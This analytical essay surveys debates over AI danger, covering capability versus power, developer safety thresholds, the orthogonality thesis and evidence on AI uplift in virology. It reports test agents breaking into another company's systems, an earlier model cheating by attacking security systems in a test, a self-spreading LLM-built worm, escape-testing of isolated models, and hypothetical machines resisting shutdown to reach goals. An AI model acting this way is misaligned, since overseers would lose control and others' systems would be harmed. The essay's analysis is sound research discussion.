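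Computer viruses may not stay on the harmless side of this line. In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark describes a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, which researchers built using language models. It works out a separate attack for each target and runs its language models on the machines it has taken over, so it gains computing power as it spreads. But if its designers programmed it to do this, the worm needn't represent what computing power is useful for, so a system could acquire power with very little strategic awareness.

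Corporations raise the opposite problem. A large drug company does research that no single scientist could match, plans years ahead, and knows what would happen if a regulator withdrew its licences. It seems to meet all three criteria, yet drug companies are not close to taking over the world. Carlsmith sets such cases aside by counting organizations made up mainly of people as human, and notes that human abilities and values constrain them. Competitors, courts and regulators also constrain them. The company also depends on staff who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, a check that would disappear if its staff were all AI systems.

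Carlsmith set the bar for capability low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He also deliberately left access out of his criteria, so a system that can only answer questions can meet them.

It is less clear that strategic awareness is necessary even for the danger Carlsmith has in mind. If holding on to its permissions helped a system succeed throughout training, the system might keep doing so out of habit. Carlsmith considers framing the argument in terms of how training generalizes, but thinks it is strongest when it assumes something like planning. That seems right, because a habit would work only against interference similar to what the system met in training, and people could interfere in a different way.

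### Whether capability brings power

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that what matters is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. They argued that intelligence is poorly defined, especially in comparisons between species, and can't be measured on a single scale. If the intrusion system were moved from a sealed computer to one with an internet connection, and then given a company's passwords and bank account, its power would grow greatly while its capability stayed the same.

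They expanded on this in a guide published later that year in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they had renamed after the essay. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI systems, and that a long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effects on society. Many of the limits on what a system can do lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a program might design a drug in an afternoon, but the trial would still take two years. They infer that people have many chances to intervene. They also think people can control AI systems without first giving them the right aims, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard.

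The AI Futures Project, the group behind a scenario called *AI 2027* in which AI soon becomes far more capable than people, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply answers the point about definitions with a joke from a 2017 paper, which used the standard objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine could be larger than a person. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet plainly is. The joke works well against the claim that nothing can be more intelligent than people, but it doesn't address the claim about power. Even a machine as large as a jumbo jet depends on fuel and a runway to fly.

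A better reply is that capable agents can acquire power. A system that writes good software can earn money and use it to rent computers and run more copies of itself. Each step requires someone's cooperation, but customers and companies that rent out computers have ordinary reasons to agree and may not ask who is paying. AI Futures Project expects the companies that first build superintelligence to use it to weaken the external limits themselves, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that power gained through other people's cooperation is easy to lose. For example, a bank can freeze an account in minutes, and even a clever account holder may be unable to unfreeze it.

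People also give AI systems access without being persuaded to. AI Futures Project cites a chatbot on "the most influential website in the world" that called itself "MechaHitler" for several hours in 2025. The company took it down briefly and put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The group argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and that cautious hospitals and courts are misleading examples. It also cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such statistics measure availability more than use. They cite a survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up only one percentage point from the year before.

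This dispute matters less for judging threats than it seems to, because an agent looking for access needs only one careless firm, whereas AI's effect on the economy depends on what typical firms do with it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, similarly argues that gradual effects don't make a technology continuous with earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, and that someone could accept one set without the other.

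In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two camps jointly recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that its behaviour may not match what people want. They also recommend that nobody give such a system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. Both camps therefore think that people should limit power as well as capability, but they disagree about whether people will still be able to do so when the systems are much more capable. The *AI 2027* camp expects methods of control that don't rely on alignment to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

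High test scores won't settle this, because both groups thought it possible that AI systems would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none of them would be very surprised if the systems still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. A more useful experiment would test successive models against the same restrictions. If each new model was better at software and strategy but no better at getting past the restrictions, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. If escapes became more common with every model, and developers could reduce them only by making the models less inclined to try, that would favour their opponents.

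An agent's capability can give it access that nobody granted. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But OpenAI then stopped some of its training and tightened its restrictions, which suggests that people were still in control. The incident is better evidence that careless confinement fails than that confinement fails in general.

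Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a better one. They have predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This prediction matters for safety because the external limits on an AI include people, such as a guard with a key, whom it might persuade.

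### The thresholds that developers use

Some AI developers have published lists of capabilities that require extra precautions, without waiting for the two camps to agree. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. If a model could open up new routes to severe harm, its capability is "Critical" and it also needs safeguards during development.

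OpenAI placed undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests on a second list, for further research, because they didn't yet meet the criteria. It dealt with persuasion outside the framework, for example by restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns. These choices make sense for a company that wants thresholds it can measure, but the harms easiest to measure may not be the most dangerous.

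In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Both conditions concern effects. The attack has to work on software whose makers have tried to secure it, so knowing how browsers work isn't enough. The model must therefore overcome some of the resistance a real intruder would face, though not necessarily a security team that notices the attack and responds. The second condition also requires planning, and hacking is among Carlsmith's examples of advanced capability, but neither condition requires strategic awareness.

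In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had, making Astra the first model to do so. Some of the evidence came from a benchmark in which models write attacks on known flaws. Because a model might do well there partly by remembering published attacks, OpenAI built a second set from more recent flaws. Experts also tested Astra's practical effectiveness much more directly by having it look for unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and it combined the ones it found into working attacks.

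Two days later OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can carry out such attacks "with the right tools and access", and that condition explains how OpenAI could call the model Critical and still sell it. The level describes capability, and OpenAI tried to control the other parts of the threat separately. It restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and added monitors that can stop unauthorized actions. It named two dangers, malicious users and a misaligned model acting on its own, which correspond to the first two ways the intrusion system could do deliberate damage.

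To test Astra's dispositions, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible tasks in a simulated environment and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Astra never tried, although an earlier model often did. This is good news, but no number of such results can prove that a model will never attack in other settings, whereas one successful attack proves that it can. A model with situational awareness might also recognize the trap.

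Anthropic's thresholds for weapons concern what a model adds to a person's abilities. Under the policy in force in May 2025, a model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. It reached the higher one if it could substantially boost the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A model can cross either without having any aims, because the user supplies them. Both thresholds are defined by practical effects, but much of the evidence concerns knowledge, because testers can't have volunteers make real weapons and have to rely heavily on exam questions, planning exercises and harmless substitutes. Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached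 the lower threshold.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chaired, says that whether people might lose control of AI systems altogether depends on whether the systems have the abilities to undermine human control, whether they tend to use them, and whether their circumstances give them the opportunity. This is much closer to a full account of a threat than a capability threshold is, but it is harder to turn into a test that a company could pass or fail.

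OpenAI has been moving in the same direction. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023.

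By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described reviewing at each stage whether the protections suit the model's capabilities and access. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it keeps the model off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to escape this isolation. Once employees and customers start using a model, it needs wider access to be useful, and safety depends more on its dispositions. The same model could therefore be safe enough to train in isolation but not to run on someone's laptop.

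## Whether the case for AI danger keeps to one meaning of intelligence

OpenAI's reviews deal with models that already exist. The best-known argument for worrying about AI is about systems that nobody has built yet, and it depends heavily on the word "intelligence". The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the word changes its meaning between the first premise and the second. They set the argument out roughly as follows:

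1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI is an existential risk, which means that it might wipe out humanity.

The first premise goes back at least to Turing, who wrote in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design even better machines, starting an "intelligence explosion" that would soon leave people far behind. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the intelligence explosion probably the most controversial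 premise among people who seriously worry about superintelligence. The first premise is stronger than it needs to be, because a risk requires only that people might lose control.

### The orthogonality thesis

The second premise is a short form of Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Someone who saves money to travel, for example, may have travel as a final goal and money only as an instrumental one. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, the thesis is that an agent could be at more or less any point on the graph.

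Chess programs range from weak to unbeatable, but they are all built to win. A programmer could reverse the scoring in a strong program so that losing counted as the best result. The program would then search through millions of positions as thoroughly as before for ways to get itself checkmated. Bostrom's own examples are a machine that counts grains of sand and one that makes as many paperclips as it can.

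The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A machine whose goal was to become as stupid as possible wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a thermostat is too simple to have the goal of proving a theorem.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. If it is true, a highly intelligent machine could want to make paperclips, but we can't infer from this how likely that is.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

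In 2014, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this kind of ability general intelligence and think it includes the ability to reflect on goals. But when Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis, he used "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental reasoning, or skill at finding means to a given goal. With that meaning the thesis is hard to deny, because the same skill can serve almost any goal.

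Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but that the conclusion doesn't follow. If they are right, the argument fails in the same way as Hempel's argument about confirmation, which seemed to work only because one word had two meanings. They add that it doesn't help to say that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because the thesis would then hold for only part of what a superintelligent agent can do, and the rest of its abilities might lead it to give up a bad goal.

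Instrumental intelligence is close to the effectiveness definition. General intelligence is broader than the inference definition, but the ability that matters most to this objection is a kind of inference. An agent that asks whether paperclips are worth making is trying to reach a true conclusion about what is worth doing, if there are any such truths.

### General intelligence in both premises

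The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing in both premises, so Müller and Cannon first try reading the second premise as a claim about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, and often do when two of them conflict. A man raised to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend his life, and stop. A machine with far greater cognitive abilities should be able to do the same.

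Müller and Cannon consider four ways to resist this conclusion: intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do so, might reflect but never change their goals, or might change their goals but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

This shows only that general intelligence allows an agent to revise its goals, while they need to show that it forces the agent to do so. The orthogonality thesis requires only that an agent *could* be highly intelligent and keep a given goal. One chemist may spend a career on vaccines and an equally clever one may spend a career on nerve gas, without either having second thoughts. But human goals cover a much smaller range than "any goal", so examples of this kind support only a modest version of the thesis.

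### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

The other repair is to read the first premise as a claim about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon point out that Go programs are already superhuman at finding means to a goal but threaten nobody, because they can consider only what happens on the board. To be dangerous, such a program would have to take the rest of the world into account.

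The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described how this might happen. He imagined a chess computer whose goal is to play as well as possible. It works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and it might conclude that killing everyone was the safest way to get them. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer, unlike ordinary chess programs, can step out of a narrow "frame" and consider a wider one, which they regard as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who has to decide what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can think like the general would stop short of questioning whether its goal is worth pursuing.

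They illustrate the question with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, which they call AlphaGo+++. People who accept the standard argument suppose that some thoughts are accessible to this machine and others are not. Müller and Cannon list four of the first kind and ten of the second, including these:

| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly not accessible |
|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
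| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Some things matter more than winning at Go. |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances. | Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. |
| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals. | Dominating the world may involve suffering and violate people's rights. |

The line between the two columns mostly follows a clear rule, though they think it is arbitrary. The thoughts on the left are about what would help the machine win, while most of those on the right are about what is worth doing apart from winning. The general's reasoning also belongs on the left. When she gives up the battle, she still wants to win the war, so she has changed her means and kept her aim. An agent that considers a wider frame can likewise find new ways to reach its goal without gaining a new goal.

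A few of the thoughts listed as inaccessible to the machine should be listed as accessible. The thought that dominating the world would cause suffering is largely a prediction, and a machine that couldn't make it would be bad at anticipating resistance. The list also includes preferring consistent goals to inconsistent ones, but the machine might have that preference for the same reason as the traveller who would otherwise keep paying to swap one holiday for another.

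Müller and Cannon have a better point about dealing with other people. A machine that wanted to bribe or deceive someone would need to understand how people think, including how they reason about right and wrong. It is hard to see how it could understand that without being able to follow an ethical argument. But it could follow the argument without being motivated by it, just as a detective can predict what a murderer will do without wanting to murder anyone.

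### How an agent judges a new goal

Two months later, the mathematician Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Taking the four possibilities in turn, he rejects the idea that a superintelligent machine couldn't reflect on its goals, because by definition it could do whatever people can. He also rejects the idea that it would change its goals without acting on the new ones, because a machine's goals are simply what it acts towards. He thinks it is an open question how often the machine would reflect on its final goals.

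The remaining question is whether reflection would change these goals. Suppose a machine that wants to make paperclips wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be better. It needs some standard for "better", and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, its standard is the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal. People sometimes reason the same way. A mother offered a happier life in return for ceasing to care about her children would probably consider what would happen to the children.

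An agent like this would still change its goal in special cases. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy it, and every paperclip the captor comes across, unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maker agrees because this will result in more paperclips.

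Häggström answers the Go example by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought may be accessible to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider it, or in the sense that the machine can conclude it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider every thought on the list, but greater intelligence makes some thoughts less accessible in the second sense, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought that killing everyone is bad is false when the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "increases suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone would be bad and do it anyway.

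This reply works well for an agent with a single fixed goal, but a person can have several goals and no single standard for deciding between them. Someone who loves both her job and her family, for example, may end up valuing one of them less. Häggström suggests that such flexibility is a sign of confusion about what we want, not of greater intelligence. Even if he is right, a machine could be confused too, especially if it learned from what people have written. The reply shows that a very capable machine could have a stable and destructive goal, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a machine.

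Häggström also does not need to say that all intelligence may be instrumental. He could grant that reflecting on goals is a separate ability and still defend the first premise, because an agent might escape human control without that ability. Good's intelligence explosion depends only on skill at designing machines. A machine that was brilliant at engineering and strategy but never reflected on its goals would be no easier to control.

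### If there are moral truths

Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning would fail under three conditions:

- Moral realism is true, so that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone happens to want.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which things these are.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that finds out will act accordingly.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The second and third conditions matter as much as the first. If moral truths exist but a machine can know them without being motivated by them, it could answer ethical questions correctly and still go on making paperclips.

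He also admits that one of his arguments is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier to do. This answer assumes an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which would be false if the Tall Order held.

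Müller and Cannon discuss two ways to block an appeal to moral truth. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. They object that people who rely on this view should say so and argue for it. The other is to suppose that a machine might know what is right but have no motivation to do it. They say that anyone who supposes this no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That seems wrong, because a machine that knows its goal is bad and pursues it anyway is a good example of what the thesis allows. Bostrom says that David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action can support the thesis, but that the thesis doesn't depend on it.

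Even if the Tall Order held, people might not be safe. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A machine that discovered this might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human beings. He suggests as a compromise that it could leave people the Milky Way. Moral insight would also fail to protect people if the machine began to reflect on its goals only after it had killed everyone.

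Häggström treats moral realism as one more uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the Tall Order holds, which would rule out catastrophe, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. Her overall estimate would be 0.7 × 20% = 14%. Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order, and he puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%. He also mentions possibilities in between, in which reflection would lead intelligent agents to one of a few stable goals. Developers would then need to find out which of these goals were good for people and start their machines close to one of the good ones.

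### Mitchell, Russell and common sense

Russell asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system, told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, decided to reduce the human population to zero. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, doubts that anything could be both superintelligent and so single-minded. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) replied that this machine would lack humanlike common sense. She argued, though she said she couldn't prove it, that a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives along with its other qualities, and that its pursuit of them would be "tempered by the common sense, values and social judgment" that general intelligence requires.

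In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) relies mainly on evidence about people. She cites research on embodied cognition, the idea that thought depends on the body and its feelings as well as the brain. She concludes that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests "pure rationality" can be separated from emotions and culture.

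But the fact that abilities go together in people is weak evidence that they must go together in machines. Before chess computers, everyone who could play like a grandmaster could also hold a conversation and cook a meal, but Deep Blue could do neither. Mitchell could fairly answer that chess is narrow and her claim is about general intelligence, but then people are her only clear example.

Mitchell also borrows a question from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered "perhaps not", because people can't use the fast calculations inside their own neurons to add up a grocery bill. A modern AI system can discuss the question and then run a program that adds up a million grocery bills. She may not count such a system as generally intelligent, but it shows that a machine can combine broad abilities with mechanical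 speed.

In February 2021, Mitchell and Russell debated the motion that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, by the AI safety researcher Alex Flint, Mitchell argued that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense that even people have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. In Flint's account, Russell answered that powerful systems could pursue either beneficial or harmful goals, and that it seems very difficult to write down everything we mean by "good" as a single objective. The Computing Community Consortium reports that he compared such a machine to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched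 turned to gold, including his food and his family.

Flint concludes that Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly for many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. Flint doesn't think they really disagreed about what powerful autonomous systems are like or whether they might be dangerous.

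The dispute is partly about a word, since Mitchell may call the universe-burning machine unintelligent without making it any less dangerous. But she also seems to think nobody could build a machine that was better than people at science, business and strategy but ruined the world for a trivial purpose. Russell thinks somebody could, and this is a disagreement about fact. They also disagree about timing. In 2019, Mitchell thought generally intelligent AI, if anyone ever created it, would take "many decades, if not centuries". Progress since then has made that estimate look much less reliable, though how much remains to be done depends on what she would accept as general intelligence.

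Common sense includes both understanding what people mean and being disposed to do it, and someone could have one without the other. A tax adviser who looks for loopholes may know what the law was supposed to achieve and use that knowledge to get round it. Mitchell's argument works only if general intelligence brings both. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing them are some evidence against her, because they showed a good deal of skill but little regard for what people would have wanted. But the break-in doesn't show that they knew it was unwelcome, so she could still say that they lacked common sense.

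### Whether the definition assumes the conclusion

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, makes a different complaint in his Reason review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence to include both understanding and acting, which "builds their conclusion into their premise". If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. He points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them.

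A definition can't make a claim about the world true. Defining a burglar as someone who breaks into houses doesn't show that there are burglars in a particular street. Similarly, if intelligence includes steering, anyone who predicts that companies will build highly intelligent machines needs evidence that those machines will be good at steering. The definition also leaves open what a machine steers towards, so one that steered the world towards a cure for malaria would count as intelligent too. Chilson's charge would succeed against anyone who used exam results to show that AI was becoming intelligent and then inferred from the definition that it would soon be steering the world.

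He also argues that markets meet Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence, because they predict scarcity through prices and steer resources to where people value them most. Nobody designed markets as a whole or fully understands them, yet according to Reason they have produced unprecedented prosperity and no existential catastrophe.

The example of markets shows that something can be good at both prediction and steering without being a catastrophe. But markets depend on people at every step and respond to what buyers want, and people who can pay don't want to die out. Those who can't pay have fared worse. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, for example, the market for whale oil and meat directed ships and labour so efficiently towards killing whales that it nearly wiped out several species. So the comparison is reassuring only if advanced AI depends on people and serves them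 as markets do, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

Chilson also argues that markets, societies and ecosystems would respond to anything an AI system did, and that nobody can predict such complex systems accurately, however fast their computers are. Both points are reasons to doubt that a machine could steer the world exactly as it likes. But to defeat people, a machine only needs to predict better than they do. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats all human players even though it can't calculate a game to the end.

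### The argument without the word

Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a column by Mitchell, quotes a version of the argument in which Russell avoids the word "intelligence". He writes that catastrophe requires only "a highly competent machine" and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. This gets rid of the ambiguity but leaves out some of the premises. A fuller version might go as follows:

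1. Developers will build systems that are better than people at bringing about chosen outcomes in most of the areas that give people power.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals persistently and find new means when the old ones fail.
3. Some of those goals will conflict with people's survival, and the systems won't give them up in time.
4. These systems will get the access they need, and people won't manage to stop them.
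5. Therefore AI might destroy humanity.

This version refers to one ability throughout, so Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity no longer applies. Chilson's charge doesn't either, because the first two premises now include the claim that developers will build steering. But the argument has four premises that need evidence. Someone who gave each an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the probability of disaster at only about 6%.

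The first premise needs evidence that a system gets results, preferably against opponents who are trying to win. Explaining how to run a company does not show that a system can run one. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, but they doubt that a system could have abilities broad enough to threaten humanity without also being able to question its goals.

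The second premise needs evidence from experiments like the one with the mouse and the cheese. Even excellent forecasts are no evidence for the premise if the system only prints them.

The orthogonality thesis matters only to the third premise. It answers the objection that a very capable system couldn't have a destructive goal, but it gives no reason to expect one. Expecting one requires evidence about which goals training produces and whether systems keep those goals when they can reconsider them. The Quanta Magazine column describes how researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips by asking people to pick the better of two short clips. Mitchell doubts that this approach can teach something as subtle as kindness. If she is right about that, but wrong that a competent machine must have humanlike values, her doubts make the third premise more likely.

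The fourth premise is about both power and capability, so the evidence for it must cover the people and institutions around a system, including careless ones.

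## How test knowledge compares with practical effect in AI systems

Evidence of what AI systems know is easier to collect than evidence of their practical effects. An examiner can put the same questions to every new model within hours, but an experiment that measures practical effects may take months. In biology, software and forecasting, researchers now have enough of both kinds of evidence to compare them.

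### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, tests knowledge of what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. The leading model at the time outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

To get a VCT question right, a candidate has to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, so small differences in knowledge produce large differences in score. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time gets the whole question right about 24% of the time, and at 85% this rises to about 44%. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts scored 21.1% on the questions without pictures. The report treats the VCT as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry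 out a harmful project from start to finish.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks modelled on the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

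The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). If two more AI users had succeeded, their group would have been ahead, so this comparison is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

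Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, after seeing the data. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of beginners would succeed at a task without AI, about 43% would succeed with it, but anything from 22% to 79% would be consistent with the interval. The AI users also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The AI models probably helped a little, but much less than the VCT results might have suggested.

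### Where the knowledge went

Zhang and colleagues found much more benefit when beginners worked at a computer. On eight sets of biology problems, people with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The group with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The 4.16 figure isn't directly comparable with 1.42, because the two studies measured success differently. But both used models from about the same time, so better models can't explain much of the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

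The models alone often did better than the beginners using them. So even in tasks without lab work, some of the models' knowledge was missing from the beginners' final answers.

Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in tests like the VCT and use technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Forty percent of the AI users never uploaded a picture of their work.

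The models in Hong's trial frequently gave incorrect advice, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026), a new analysis of the participants' conversations with them. The beginners' lack of hands-on skill therefore wasn't the only obstacle. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people.

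This also makes the VCT result weaker evidence of knowledge. Whoever writes an exam question has already chosen which facts matter and left out most of the others. In the laboratory, a model had to work out what a confused beginner was asking, which of the available materials were relevant, and what had probably gone wrong. This also requires drawing true conclusions from varied evidence, and the models were worse at it than their scores suggested.

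Other evidence suggests a larger practical effect. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a study in which non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with those using only the internet. If 20% succeeded with the internet alone, about 54% would succeed with AI. AISI also reports that in its internal studies, beginners with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues checked for this link in only one task, growing cells, and found none. AISI gave no success rates or comparison group for its laboratory studies, so they carry less weight than the randomized trial for now.

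### Later models

The participants in Hong's trial used the best models of mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes in a post for the AI-testing non-profit METR (2026) that companies released four new frontier models during the trial. He adds that such a trial measures the combined effect of a model's ability and people's skill at using it, either of which could have improved since.

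Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the models in the trial, which removes one obstacle for beginners. The 2025 result is therefore not a good reason to think that current models give beginners little help. But better advice doesn't show how many beginners would now finish the core tasks, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The 2025 result also couldn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who would be better at spotting mistakes, or whether a beginner could set up a laboratory, since the participants had one ready for them.

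Newer systems can also do some of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that combine biology with software, reports that leading agents match or beat human experts. One model, o4-mini-high, also wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA. With a robot, nobody has to learn to use a pipette, but somebody has to own the robot.

Choosing what to do next is still difficult for these agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests them on 20 moments at which a real laboratory had to decide on its next step. It gives agents the laboratory's records without the decision, then compares each agent's choice with the laboratory's. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that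 they had the knowledge they needed. A system can therefore draw the right conclusions and still fail to act on them. The scores may be somewhat too low, because an experiment the laboratory didn't choose could have been just as good.

A large benefit in the laboratory wouldn't translate directly into danger either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit. They associated this result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This fits the earlier account of a threat, since an attacker also needs a motive and access to materials.

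### Code that people write, release and use

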